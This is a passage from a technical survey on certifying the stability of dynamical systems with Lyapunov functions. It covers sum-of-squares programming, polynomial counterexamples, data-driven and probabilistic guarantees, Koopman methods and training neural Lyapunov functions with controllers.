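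Alternating search also needs a valid V to start from, and both methods normally got one from linearisation. When Olucak and Cunis instead started the robot-arm problem from polynomials that violated every condition, the alternating search could not begin. The sequential method found a valid answer at all eleven sizes, although in four cases it stopped before optimising that answer. Olucak and Cunis prove convergence only from starting points close enough to a solution, so the method may still fail from others.

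### How the cost grows

If V has degree four and the dynamics have degree three, V' has degree six. Its Gram matrix needs a row for every monomial up to degree three, which makes C(n + 3, 3) rows in n variables, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. V' can have C(n + 6, 6) coefficients, and the solver also has to satisfy one linear equation for each.

| States | Rows of the Gram matrix | Distinct entries | Equations |
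|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 55 | 28 |
| 6 | 84 | 3,570 | 924 |
| 12 | 455 | 103,740 | 18,564 |
| 100 | 176,851 | about 15.6 billion | about 1.7 billion |

With 100 states, storing the matrix's distinct entries in double precision would take about 125 gigabytes. The matrix also grows with the degree of V. For 12 states, a sixth-degree V increases it from 455 rows to 1,820.

The sequential method could handle a robot arm with 24 states because Olucak and Cunis had approximated the arm's dynamics with quadratic polynomials, which keeps the degrees low. Even so, doubling the number of states from 12 to 24 multiplied the method's running time by almost 200. Some software reduces the matrices by exploiting symmetry or by exploiting sparsity, where each variable interacts with only a few others. Another approach allows only diagonally dominant Gram matrices, in which each diagonal entry is at least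 as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Imposing that condition takes much less computation, but it rules out many valid certificates.

Discrete time is harder still because the decrease condition involves V(F(x)). Substituting a cubic F into a quartic V gives a polynomial of degree twelve, compared with six in continuous time.

### Nonnegative polynomials that are not sums of squares

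The stricter condition excludes some valid functions. The standard example is the Motzkin polynomial,

M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y² is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But M is not a sum of squares. If it were, none of the polynomials being squared could contain x³ or y³, since M has no x⁶ or y⁶ term. The absence of x⁴ and y⁴ then rules out x² and y², and the absence of x² and y² in turn rules out x and y. Only 1, xy, x²y and xy² are left, and among their products x²y² arises only as (xy)². Its coefficient would therefore be a sum of squares of real numbers, which cannot equal −3.

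Multiplying by (x² + y²)² removes the problem:

(x² + y²)²M = x²y²(x² + y² + 1)(x² + y² − 2)² + (x² − y²)².

The right-hand side expands into a sum of squares, which still proves that M is nonnegative, but the proof uses a polynomial of degree ten instead of six.

The same gap affects the search for Lyapunov functions. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2012), in *Converse results on existence of sum of squares Lyapunov functions*, give a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function of a certain degree, but sum-of-squares programming finds none of that degree. So if a sum-of-squares program has no solution, the system may still be stable, and may even have a polynomial Lyapunov function of the degree searched.

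### Stable systems with no polynomial Lyapunov function

Raising the degree does not always help. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Parrilo studied the system

x' = −x + xy, y' = −y

in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011). All its trajectories converge to the origin, and V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves it. To check this, let w = x²/(1 + x²), which is at least 0 and less than 1. Then

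V' = −2w + 2wy − 2y² = −2[(y − w/2)² + w(1 − w/4)],

which is negative except at the origin. Since V also goes to infinity in every direction, all its sublevel sets are bounded, and the argument applies to the whole plane.

No polynomial can do the same, because x can grow exponentially before it starts to shrink. From (k, k), the trajectory reaches (e^(k−1), 1) at time ln k. With k = 10, it goes from (10, 10) to about (8,103, 1) in 2.3 time units. A Lyapunov function must be smaller at the second state than at the first. But as k increases, a polynomial grows at most like a power of k at the first state and exponentially at the second, unless it doesn't depend on x along the line y = 1. (In that case, the same comparison works on another line, y = α, starting from (k, αk) for a suitable α.) Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov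 Analysis* (2012), proves the result this way. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) shows that ratios of polynomials fail on this system too.

The obstacle lies far from the origin. Near it the system behaves like x' = −x, y' = −y, so quadratic functions work there. With V = x² + cy²,

V' = 2x²(y − 1) − 2cy²,

and a short calculation shows that this is negative throughout the ellipse V < 6.75c, except at the origin. By increasing c, we can make the ellipse as wide as we like in x, although it never extends beyond |y| ≈ 2.6. The example therefore rules out a global polynomial certificate, while an engineer usually needs one only for a limited range of states. Researchers have also used the system to test neural Lyapunov functions.

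A more recent example fails even near the origin. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, give a two-dimensional system with integer coefficients in which every term is cubic. In polar coordinates it is

r' = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ' = r².

The state circles the origin. Its distance from the origin can grow about 31-fold within a quarter turn but shrinks by a factor of more than 500 over each full turn. A Lyapunov function must therefore weight directions very differently. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that no polynomial of any degree can do this, and they checked their main result in the proof assistant Lean. This disproves Ahmadi's conjecture that every stable system whose terms all have the same degree has a polynomial Lyapunov function. An earlier example in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational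 Coefficients* (2018) also had no polynomial Lyapunov function near the origin, but it mixed terms of different degrees.

They also give a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of polynomials:

(x² + y²) · ((x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²))⁵.

### When polynomials suffice

Matthew Peet proved that systems converging exponentially fast near the equilibrium do have polynomial Lyapunov functions on bounded sets, as *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) reports. The cubic system above does not contradict this, because its linearisation is zero and its trajectories converge more slowly than exponentially.

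*Estimating the Region of Attraction Using Polynomial Optimization* (Mohammadi and Peet, 2017) extends the result to the region of attraction itself. Suppose the region is bounded and has a maximal Lyapunov function, one that goes to infinity at the boundary, with enough continuous derivatives. Suppose also that, on each of its sublevel sets, this function lies between two positive multiples of ‖x‖² and decreases at a rate of at least a third positive multiple of ‖x‖². Then, for any distance ε > 0, some polynomial Lyapunov function has a sublevel set that comes within ε of every state in the region.

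The theorem does not guarantee that a computer will find the polynomial, because it gives no limit on the degree and the polynomial might satisfy the conditions without the expressions in them being sums of squares. Mohammadi and Peet propose a search that repeatedly enlarges the area on which V must decrease, until the solver fails. They conjecture that this search converges to the true region.

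Sum-of-squares programming can also search over ratios of polynomials like those of Vannelli and Vidyasagar. Valmorbida and Anderson look for V = V_N/(γ − R), where V_N and R are polynomials, and certify the set R < γ, whose shape can differ from the sublevel sets of V_N. One condition is that trajectories on the edge R = γ point inwards. A multiplier p turns this into a polynomial inequality,

−∇R · f > p(γ − R),

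and p can take either sign because the right-hand side is zero on the edge. The unknowns multiply each other again, so Valmorbida and Anderson alternate between them, with an algorithm that is guaranteed to enlarge the estimate at each iteration.

### Neural-network controllers

A neural network is not a polynomial, but polynomial constraints can describe what its units do. A ReLU unit with input v and output φ satisfies

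φ ≥ 0, φ ≥ v, φ(φ − v) = 0,

and the only φ that satisfies all three is the larger of v and 0. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, treat the output of every unit as an extra variable and attach a multiplier to each constraint. The decrease condition then has to hold for every combination of states and outputs that satisfies the constraints.

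The description is exact for ReLU units, but for tanh, another common nonlinear function, it is only a bound. When v is positive, tanh v lies between αv and v, and the order reverses when v is negative, so φ = tanh v satisfies (φ − αv)(v − φ) ≥ 0 in both cases. The slope α depends on how large |v| can get. It is 0.76 if |v| is at most 1 but only 0.33 if |v| can reach 3. Newton and Papachristodoulou therefore choose a box of states and compute the range of every unit's input over that box. A smaller box gives tighter constraints, so if the solver fails, they shrink the box and try again.

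They report three examples:

- The first is a spring with a cubic force, controlled by a ReLU network with two layers of two units. A fourth-degree V proved that every trajectory converges. When they linearised the spring and bounded the cubic force instead of using it directly, they could prove stability only within a radius of 0.2. The spring is globally stable without a controller, however, so this is an easy case.
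- The second system has three states and is unstable without control. The controller is a tanh network with five layers of five units, and a quadratic V certified a good approximation of the true region of attraction.
- The third is an inverted pendulum with limited motor torque and a network of the same size. A fourth-degree V, computed for angles up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) either side of upright, certified a visibly larger region than an earlier method had. Two other published methods found no solution.

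The pendulum's equation contains sin θ, so Newton and Papachristodoulou introduce another variable for θ − sin θ and bound it. They handle an uncertain parameter the same way. A quadratic V proved stability for any pendulum length between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, although they had to reduce the range of angles to 0.1 radians.

The amount of computation depends on the size of the network as well as the number of states. Twenty-five units and three states give 28 variables, and a full Gram matrix for a sixth-degree polynomial in those variables has 4,495 rows. Keeping V and the multipliers at low degree makes the problem smaller, and Newton and Papachristodoulou suggest exploiting sparsity for larger systems. Still, these networks are far smaller than those in most learned controllers. The method also requires the equations of the system being controlled, although some variants use trajectory data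 instead.

### What a numerical solution proves

In exact arithmetic, a positive semidefinite Gram matrix is a complete proof that its polynomial is a sum of squares. But solvers use rounded arithmetic and stop when the remaining error is small. Olucak and Cunis, for instance, treat a constraint as satisfied when its violation is at most 10⁻⁶.

This can make a false claim look true. In the running example with γ = 1 + 10⁻⁷, the expression that should be a sum of squares is −2 × 10⁻⁷x². This is negative everywhere except at the origin, but the violation is within the tolerance. The interval that appears to be certified includes states just above 1, from which x goes to infinity.

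Leaving a margin solves the problem. The computed form zᵀQz differs from the polynomial p by a small remainder. Spreading the remainder's coefficients over the entries of Q gives a matrix that matches p exactly. If the smallest eigenvalue of Q is larger than the size of this correction, the new matrix is still positive semidefinite and the proof is valid. In the running example, the expression at γ = 0.999 is 0.002x², which leaves a margin 2,000 times the tolerance.

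A Gram matrix that is not strictly positive definite leaves no margin for rounding error. Because V' is zero at the equilibrium, any Gram matrix that includes the monomial 1 has a zero on its diagonal and so cannot be strictly positive definite. Leaving that monomial out usually fixes this. If every Gram matrix for the remaining monomials still has a zero eigenvalue, even a small rounding error could make that eigenvalue negative, so one has to find a decomposition in exact arithmetic.

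## Fitting Lyapunov functions to trajectory data when the equations are unknown

Zubov's equation and sum-of-squares programming both require a formula for the dynamics. For many machines we have no accurate formula, only recordings of how the state moved. Each recording gives pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is the rate of change measured at the state xᵢ. For any candidate V, ∇V(xᵢ) · yᵢ is the value of V' at xᵢ, so we can check the decrease condition there without knowing f. To fit V, we can write it as a weighted sum of chosen functions. The condition at each sample is then a linear inequality in the weights, and standard software can handle thousands of these at once.

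The conditions must hold at every state, but data cover only finitely many. Suppose we record trajectories of the running example from starting points in [−0.8, 0.8]. They all stay in the interval, and V = x² falls along every one, so the fit is perfect. V rises beyond |x| = 1, where the state runs away, but the recordings don't show this. No method can determine from recordings in this interval, however many we make, whether the trajectory from 1.1 converges, because a system that follows x' = −x + x³ up to |x| = 0.8 and x' = −0.36x beyond it would produce exactly the same data, and all its trajectories converge.

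The gaps between samples pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Closing them takes an assumption about how fast the dynamics can vary.

### Covering the gaps between samples

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. If V' has Lipschitz constant L and is at most −m at a sample, then it is negative at every state less than m/L from that sample. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses this fact to grow a trusted region sample by sample. If the samples' neighbourhoods together cover a region, the decrease condition holds throughout it.

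The number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension. If L = 10 and the margin m is 0.1, each sample covers the points within a distance of 0.01. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, each neighbourhood is a cube of side 0.02. Covering a cube of side 2 then takes about 100 samples per axis, or 10⁴ samples in 2 dimensions, 10¹² in 6 and 10²⁴ in 12. At a billion evaluations per second, the 12-dimensional case would take about 30 million years. Doubling the margin would reduce the number of samples by a factor of 4,096, but the evaluations would still take thousands of years.

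A grid covers the whole region, so the result is a proof. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that random samples give the same guarantee only with a stated confidence, because they may miss part of the region by chance.

Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, build the covering argument into the training of a neural network. They treat the system as a black box that returns the next state. Training continues until η + Lr ≤ 0, where η is the worst value of the conditions over the samples and r is the greatest distance from any state to a sample. They certify that trajectories under the same input converge to each other, so their V takes a pair of states. They report success on a one-dimensional system and a two-dimensional model of an electric motor,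 each after 10 to 15 minutes of training. For the motor, η = −0.01, r = 0.004 and L is about 1.50, so η + Lr is about −0.004.

This conclusion depends on L, which depends on how strongly the next state varies with the current one. Basu and colleagues estimate that sensitivity from samples as 0.048. But the paper's motor equations multiply the armature current by 0.9 at each step, so the sensitivity is at least 0.9. With that value, L is about 2.7 and the sum is slightly positive. The motor is stable, but the calculation doesn't prove it. In general, a Lipschitz constant estimated from samples is a guess about what happens between them, so a guarantee that relies on one is not a proof.

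### Why no margin survives at the equilibrium

V' is zero at the equilibrium, so at a distance r from it, V' can be no lower than −Lr. A sample there certifies only states closer than r to the sample, which excludes the equilibrium. For smooth V and f, |V'| typically shrinks even faster, like r². In the running example, V' is −0.0198 at x = 0.1 and −0.0002 at x = 0.01, and its Lipschitz constant L is about 1.09 on [−0.8, 0.8]. Covering one side from 0.8 down to 0.1 takes two samples. Reaching 0.01 takes about 27 and reaching 0.001 about 270, and no finite number of samples reaches 0.

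The conditions that Basu and colleagues use have the same problem. For a pair of equal states, they require both V ≤ η and V ≥ −η, which is impossible when η is negative. The reported negative values of η can therefore be valid only if the check leaves out such pairs.

One remedy is to cover an exclusion zone by linearisation, but this requires the slopes of f at the equilibrium and a bound on its second derivatives. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) avoids the problem for homogeneous systems, where scaling the state by a factor scales the dynamics by a fixed power of that factor. Sampling the unit sphere is then enough. For example, with x' = −x³ and V = x², V' is −2 at x = ±1, and scaling gives V' = −2x⁴ everywhere else.

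A weaker goal can also avoid the difficulty at the equilibrium. *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* (2026) requires only that the state stay inside a funnel, a set of limits that change over time, so V has to decrease only near the funnel's edge. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025), which replaces an online optimiser with stored solutions, allows gaps between samples in proportion to the remaining cost plus a small constant, so samples must be dense near the target but can be sparse elsewhere. The constant keeps their number finite but loosens the performance guarantee close to the target.

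### Considering every system that fits the data

One can also bound f instead of V'. If f has Lipschitz constant at most M, then at any state x, f(x) lies in the ball of radius M‖x − xᵢ‖ around yᵢ for every sample i.

In the running example, M = 2 is a valid bound on [−1, 1]. A measurement at x = 0.5 gives a rate of −0.375, so at x = 0.6 the rate must be between −0.575 and −0.175. V = x² therefore decreases there for every equation consistent with the bound and the measurement. At x = 0.8 the possible rates run from −0.975 to 0.225, so the measurement doesn't show whether V decreases.

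*Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru, 2025) turns this idea into a convex problem. The balls are described by polynomial inequalities in the state and the unknown rate, so sum-of-squares programming can treat the rate as an extra variable, even when the dynamics are not polynomial. A state succeeds if the trajectory from it stays in an allowed set and is in a target set at a finite time T. The method computes an outer approximation, a set containing every state that succeeds for at least one system consistent with the data. If M is correct, this proves that every state outside the set fails, apart from the solver's numerical error, but not that any state inside succeeds.

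Their one-dimensional test system moves towards 0 when |x| < 0.5 and away from 0 when |x| > 0.5. The state must be in [−0.25, 0.25] after one time unit, and M is 1. The true region is |x| ≤ 0.34, and three samples, at −1, 0 and 1, give the outer bound |x| ≤ 0.408. In two dimensions they used 50 random samples and degree-10 polynomials, and their plots show an outer set close to the true region.

An engineer usually needs the inner approximation, the states from which every consistent system succeeds. Khattabi and colleagues formulate this problem but do not test it. For the one-dimensional system we can solve it by hand:

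- The three samples are consistent with x' = x near 0. The state could then grow by a factor of e in one time unit, so success is guaranteed only from |x| ≤ 0.25/e, or about 0.092.
- Adding the samples at ±0.3 that they use in a second test extends the guarantee to |x| ≤ 0.32, almost the whole true region.

Even then, the data do not prove convergence to 0, because they are also consistent with a system whose state moves away from 0 and settles at about 0.204, inside the target set. More samples narrow the range of such systems but cannot exclude them all, because close to 0 the Lipschitz bound allows rates of either sign.

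The method also weakens over long times, because rescaling T to one time unit multiplies M by T, and a large M constrains f only weakly between samples. The matrices grow like C(2n + d + 1, d) for n states and degree d. At degree 10 this is 3,003 for two states and about 1.1 million for six.

### Guarantees with a probability attached

A statistical guarantee bounds how often V fails but does not rule out failure. Suppose a fixed V decreases along all of N independent test trajectories. If V failed on a fraction p of possible trajectories, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − p)^N, which is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. So after 300 trajectories without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that V fails on at most 1% of trajectories drawn the same way, whatever the dimension of the system.

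In the running example, suppose the starting points are drawn uniformly from [−1.01, 1.01]. Just under 1% of this interval lies beyond ±1, and the probability that 300 draws all miss those parts is about 5%. The statement "at most 1%" would still be true, but the trajectory from every state in those parts goes to infinity.

This calculation requires choosing V before drawing the test trajectories. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi and colleagues (2020) bound the probability that a V fitted to the data fails on a new trajectory. They leave noisy measurements and random disturbances to future work. They also give no lower bounds on the amount of data needed, so it is unclear how conservative their results are.

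Extending such a result to every state makes it depend on the dimension again. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) bounds the violation at any state by adding a statistical error, which shrinks like 1/√N with the number of samples N, to a Lipschitz term for the distance between samples. Covering a region of diameter D in d dimensions can take up to (2D/r)^d balls of radius r.

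Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, seek a probability that the policy is stable at all. Their system is random, and stability means that the expected squared distance from the target tends to zero. They run several trajectories of T steps and average

V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) + αc(s_t)

over all steps, where s_t is the state at step t, α is a positive constant and c is the squared distance, capped at a maximum. If this average is at most −ε and T is large enough, their theorem gives a probability of stability that rises with the number of trajectories. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of states settles down at a known rate.

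However, no data can satisfy both conditions. V lies between 0 and some maximum B. The changes in V along a trajectory add up to its final value minus its initial value, which is at least −B, so ε can be at most B/T. The theorem requires T^(1−γ) ≥ b/ε, where b is larger than B and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly the distribution settles. But b/ε is then larger than T, while T^(1−γ) is at most T. As stated, the theorem gives no guarantee for any finite set of trajectories.

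Han and colleagues tested their method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, a system with four state variables. They used 20 trajectories of 250 steps for each update, whereas their published settings would require at least 150,000 steps per trajectory. The trained policy stabilised the cart and pole from the starting positions shown, while REINFORCE, the standard algorithm that their method extends, left the pole oscillating. The fit succeeded in simulation, but the experiment does not establish a probability of stability.

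### Carrying a certificate over from a model

Another approach is to fit a model to the data, find a Lyapunov function for the model and then allow for the model's error. Suppose the model is x' = −x + x³ and the true rate differs from it by at most 0.05. With V = x²,

V' ≤ −2x²(1 − x²) + 0.1|x|,

which is negative for |x| between about 0.05 and 0.97. Trajectories that start in this range end up within about 0.05 of the origin, but they may not converge to it. If the error is instead at most 0.05|x|, so that it vanishes at the origin, then V' ≤ −2x²(0.95 − x²) and the same function proves convergence from |x| < 0.97.

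*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives an error bound of this second kind from known Lipschitz constants, assuming the model is exact at the equilibrium. The paper points out that the guarantee is only as certain as the error bound, so a bound that holds with 95% confidence gives a guarantee with 95% confidence rather than a proof.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, extend the argument to the distribution of a random system's state. The goal might be for a robot's speeds across many runs to have a certain mean and spread. They describe the distribution by a list of parameters and use a value function as the Lyapunov function. Two errors then matter:

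- Δ_f is the largest error in the value of the next distribution that comes from the model predicting that distribution wrongly.
- Δ_U is the largest difference between the learned value function and the true one.

If the learned function falls by σ in the model, the true function falls by at least σ − Δ_f − 2Δ_U in the real system. Δ_U appears twice because the decrease condition compares two values of the function. As in the running example, decrease is guaranteed only where σ exceeds Δ_f + 2Δ_U. Since σ goes to zero at the target, full convergence requires the errors to shrink fast enough there too.

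The theorem's conclusion is certain if the error bounds are certain, and probabilistic if they hold only with a given probability. Shen and colleagues assume these bounds rather than derive them from a given amount of data. They checked the certificates on a linear system with one state variable. They also trained policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and evaluated each method on five training runs with 64 episodes each. Their best method kept the robot's speeds close to the target distribution, but they did not establish a certificate for any of these policies.

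### Koopman features

In 1931 the mathematician Bernard Koopman showed that nonlinear dynamics become linear if one follows functions of the state instead of the state itself. The most useful functions, called eigenfunctions, satisfy

∇φ · f = λφ,

so that φ(x(t)) = e^(λt) φ(x(0)). If λ has a negative real part, |φ|² decreases along trajectories. Adding up |φ|² for enough eigenfunctions gives a Lyapunov function. In the running example, φ = x/√(1 − x²) is an eigenfunction with λ = −1. Its square is x²/(1 − x²), the maximal Lyapunov function from the discussion of Zubov's equation.

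In general the eigenfunctions have to be approximated. One chooses a finite set of features, computes how each changes along the dynamics and projects the result back onto the same features. This gives a matrix, whose eigenvectors approximate the eigenfunctions. With the features x and x³, the rates of change are

−x + x³ and −3x³ + 3x⁵.

Dropping the x⁵ term and solving for λ = −1 gives φ = x + x³/2, the start of the power series for the exact answer. Its square still decreases along trajectories everywhere in (−1, 1) except at 0, so in this case the approximation still covers the whole region.

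With data, one can fit the matrix by least squares to the features at successive recorded states. The candidate then has errors from both the data and the projection. Bierwart and Mauroy (2026), in *A numerical Koopman-based framework to estimate regions of attraction*, avoid the data errors by assuming known equations and using no trajectories, so their results show how well the method works when data are not the limitation.

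Candidates are checked by sum-of-squares programming or on an adaptive grid. The grid divides the region into cells, and the program uses the formula for V' to bound its slope in each cell. A cell passes if the largest value of V' at its corners, plus half the cell's diagonal times the slope bound, is negative. If a cell fails, the program splits it and tests the pieces, stopping at a minimum cell size. If the dynamics are not polynomial, the check uses a polynomial approximation and adds a bound on its error.

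| Test system | Dimension | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring that weakens with distance | 2 | Sum of squares and grid | Proof, with a small exclusion zone when using the grid |
| Two coupled oscillators | 2 | Sum of squares | Proof only if the estimated error bound is correct |
| Feedback containing a square root | 2 | Sum of squares | Proof only if the estimated error bounds are correct |
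| Replicator system | 4 | Sum of squares | Proof for a set estimated at 60% of the region |
| Replicator systems | 5 to 14 | 50,000 sampled states | Fit |

The error bounds are the weak point for the oscillators and the square-root system. Bierwart and Mauroy chose the constants for the oscillators by inspection. Elsewhere, by default, they multiply the largest error found at sampled points by 1.5. For the square-root system they also had to combine two functions, because one was too inaccurate near the origin and the other too inaccurate far from it.

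Replicator systems model how the shares of competing types in a population change. With four types, the samples alone suggested that a sublevel set covered 75% of the region of attraction, compared with the 60% that Bierwart and Mauroy could prove. With five or more types, sum-of-squares programming was no longer feasible. Well-tuned candidates still decreased at almost all of the 50,000 samples, but the largest sublevel set containing no samples where the candidate failed to decrease covered less of the region as the dimension increased.

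## Training neural networks as Lyapunov functions, alone or with a controller

Koopman candidates combine features chosen in advance, whereas a neural network learns its features during training. The same training run can also adjust a controller. The networks described under Zubov's equation had to match one particular function, but most of the methods below accept any function that satisfies the inequalities in the definition of a Lyapunov function.

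### The standard loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly a candidate violates the conditions. The usual one comes from Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, a paper first presented in 2019. For sampled states x₁, …, x_N it is

V(0)² + (1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V'(xᵢ)) ].

The term V(0)² penalises any nonzero value at the equilibrium. The term with −V is positive only at samples where V is negative, and the term with V' is positive only at samples where V increases. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to lower the total.

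Every Lyapunov function has zero loss, but so does the constant function V = 0 at every state of every system, so training usually requires a margin. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) trains an ordinary network to exceed a small multiple of the distance from the origin, up to a cap, and to decrease by at least δ per step. No function can meet a fixed δ > 0 close to the origin, because V is already near its minimum there. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* avoids this problem by applying the decrease term only outside a small ball around the origin. It also adds to V' the largest increase that a disturbance of known size could cause, so the trained function has to decrease even in the worst case.

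Margins do not help with states that nobody sampled. In the running example x' = −x + x³, take a grid of samples 0.1 apart from −0.9 to 0.9 and the candidate

V = x² + 0.05 sin²(10πx).

The second term and its slope are zero at every grid point, so V' there equals the V' of the valid function x², and the loss is exactly zero. The candidate still fails between samples, where V' reaches about +0.16 at x = 0.575. Zero loss shows only that the samples contain no violation.

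### A learner and a falsifier

Chang and colleagues dealt with the gaps by pairing the training program, which they call the learner, with a falsifier, a second program that searches for violations. The learner adjusts a small network V together with the coefficients of a linear controller. V uses tanh units because the falsifier needs a formula for V's slope everywhere, and ReLU units have kinks where the slope is undefined.

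The falsifier is dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints on real numbers. It searches the region, excluding a small zone, for a state where V ≤ 0 or V' ≥ 0. If dReal determines that none exists, the conditions hold throughout the rest of the region. Otherwise it returns a state, which is added to the training samples, and training continues. Because dReal works to a numerical tolerance, some of the states it returns do not violate the conditions, but adding them to the samples does no harm.

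Training from a random controller rarely worked, so training starts from the linear–quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear policy that minimises a quadratic cost for the linearised system. On an inverted pendulum, the final V satisfied the conditions at every state within a distance of 6 from upright, except in the exclusion zone. Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than with LQR across their examples.

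The method scaled badly, with learning taking about 235 times as long and checking about 760 times as long for a two-link robot, which has four state variables, as for the pendulum, which has two. For that robot and for a hovering fan with six state variables, Chang and colleagues also had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those proofs establish weaker conditions than the definition requires.

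Researchers have since replaced nearly every part of the design:

| Part | Chang and colleagues | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity of V | Term in the loss | Guaranteed by the network's architecture |
| Controller | Linear | Neural network |
| Source of violations | dReal | Gradient search |
| Final proof | dReal | Bound propagation or mixed-integer programming |
| Where V must decrease | The whole training region | Only a sublevel set |
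| Starting point | LQR | LQR, or a training stage based on Zubov's equation |

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) trained a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function, but they used a third network to approximate the system's dynamics. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) worked directly with the nonlinear equations by computing guaranteed bounds on them. They used gradient search to find violations of the Lyapunov conditions.

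### Building positivity into the network

The conditions V(0) = 0 and V > 0 elsewhere don't involve the dynamics, so a suitable formula for V can satisfy them whatever the weights are. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where φ is an ordinary network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Subtracting φ(0) makes V zero at the origin. The matrix εI + RᵀR is positive definite, so the last term is positive everywhere else.

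An input-convex network is one whose output is a convex function of its input, because the weights between its hidden layers cannot be negative. Ledesma Martin and Pauli turn such a network h into a candidate with

V(x) = max(0, h(x) − h(0)) + ε‖x‖₁,

or with ε‖x‖² as the last term. Every sublevel set is then convex and so consists of a single piece. This rules out distant pieces like the one in the spring example, where V was also small far from the origin. It also means that no sublevel set can match a region of attraction that curves like a banana.

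A Polyak–Łojasiewicz network takes the form

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G maps each state to a vector of the same length and can neither squeeze nor stretch distances too much:

μ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ ν‖x − y‖.

Setting y = 0 shows that V lies between (μ²/2)‖x‖² and (ν²/2)‖x‖². The lower bound makes V positive and keeps every sublevel set bounded. The two bounds together limit how elongated the sublevel sets can be, since the set V ≤ c contains a ball of radius √(2c)/ν and fits inside a ball of radius √(2c)/μ.

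The name refers to an inequality, here ‖∇V‖² ≥ 2μ²V, which implies that ∇V is zero only at the origin. A Lyapunov function needs this property because V' = ∇V · f must be negative everywhere else. In the running example, however, the upper bound lets such a network represent x² but not the maximal Lyapunov function x²/(1 − x²), which exceeds every quadratic as x approaches 1.

None of these architectures guarantees decrease, which depends on the dynamics and still needs training and proof.

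### How the architectures compare

Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained each kind of candidate with a neural controller on two discrete-time tasks, each with two state variables. In one, a motor holds a pendulum upright. In the other, a vehicle moving at constant speed follows a circular path, and the state is its distance from the path and its heading error. The neural candidates each had 321 to 342 parameters.

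They first certified a sublevel set inside the training box. They then checked successive rings around the box, without retraining, until one failed, and computed a larger set. The table gives the mean certified areas over five runs.

| Candidate | Pendulum, training box | Pendulum, enlarged | Path, training box | Path, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
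| Network with norm term | 24.5 | 112.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Input-convex, ‖x‖₁ term | 50.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Input-convex, ‖x‖² term | 33.6 | 211.5 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic, xᵀPx | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz network did best in three of the four columns. In the fourth, the enlarged path-tracking region, the plain quadratic function beat it by a factor of 2.3. The quadratic also beat every other network in all four columns. Guaranteed positivity can't explain the difference, since the network with a norm term also has it and came last every time.

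A rounder shape is a more likely explanation. Lowering ν from 16 to 1, with μ fixed at 0.5, increased the enlarged pendulum region from 232 to 1,511 and the path-tracking region from 18.8 to 27.1. The path-tracking region did not grow steadily, though, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli made only one run per setting.

The pendulum task is also easy. The motor's maximum torque is about eight times that of gravity, so it can overpower gravity at any angle, and a simple V may be enough. A more flexible V might matter more with weaker motors.

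All these certificates leave an exclusion zone around the target, so, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out, they don't establish convergence to it.

### Counterexample-guided training, step by step

Training on random samples usually leaves violations in places the samples missed. Counterexample-guided training looks for these places and trains on them. With a neural controller, a typical run goes as follows:

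1. Compute the LQR policy and train the controller network to imitate it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli then train V alone against this fixed policy, so that V has a reasonable shape before both networks start to change.
2. Draw random states and move each one uphill on the violation by following its gradient, pulling the state back whenever it leaves the box. This procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD.
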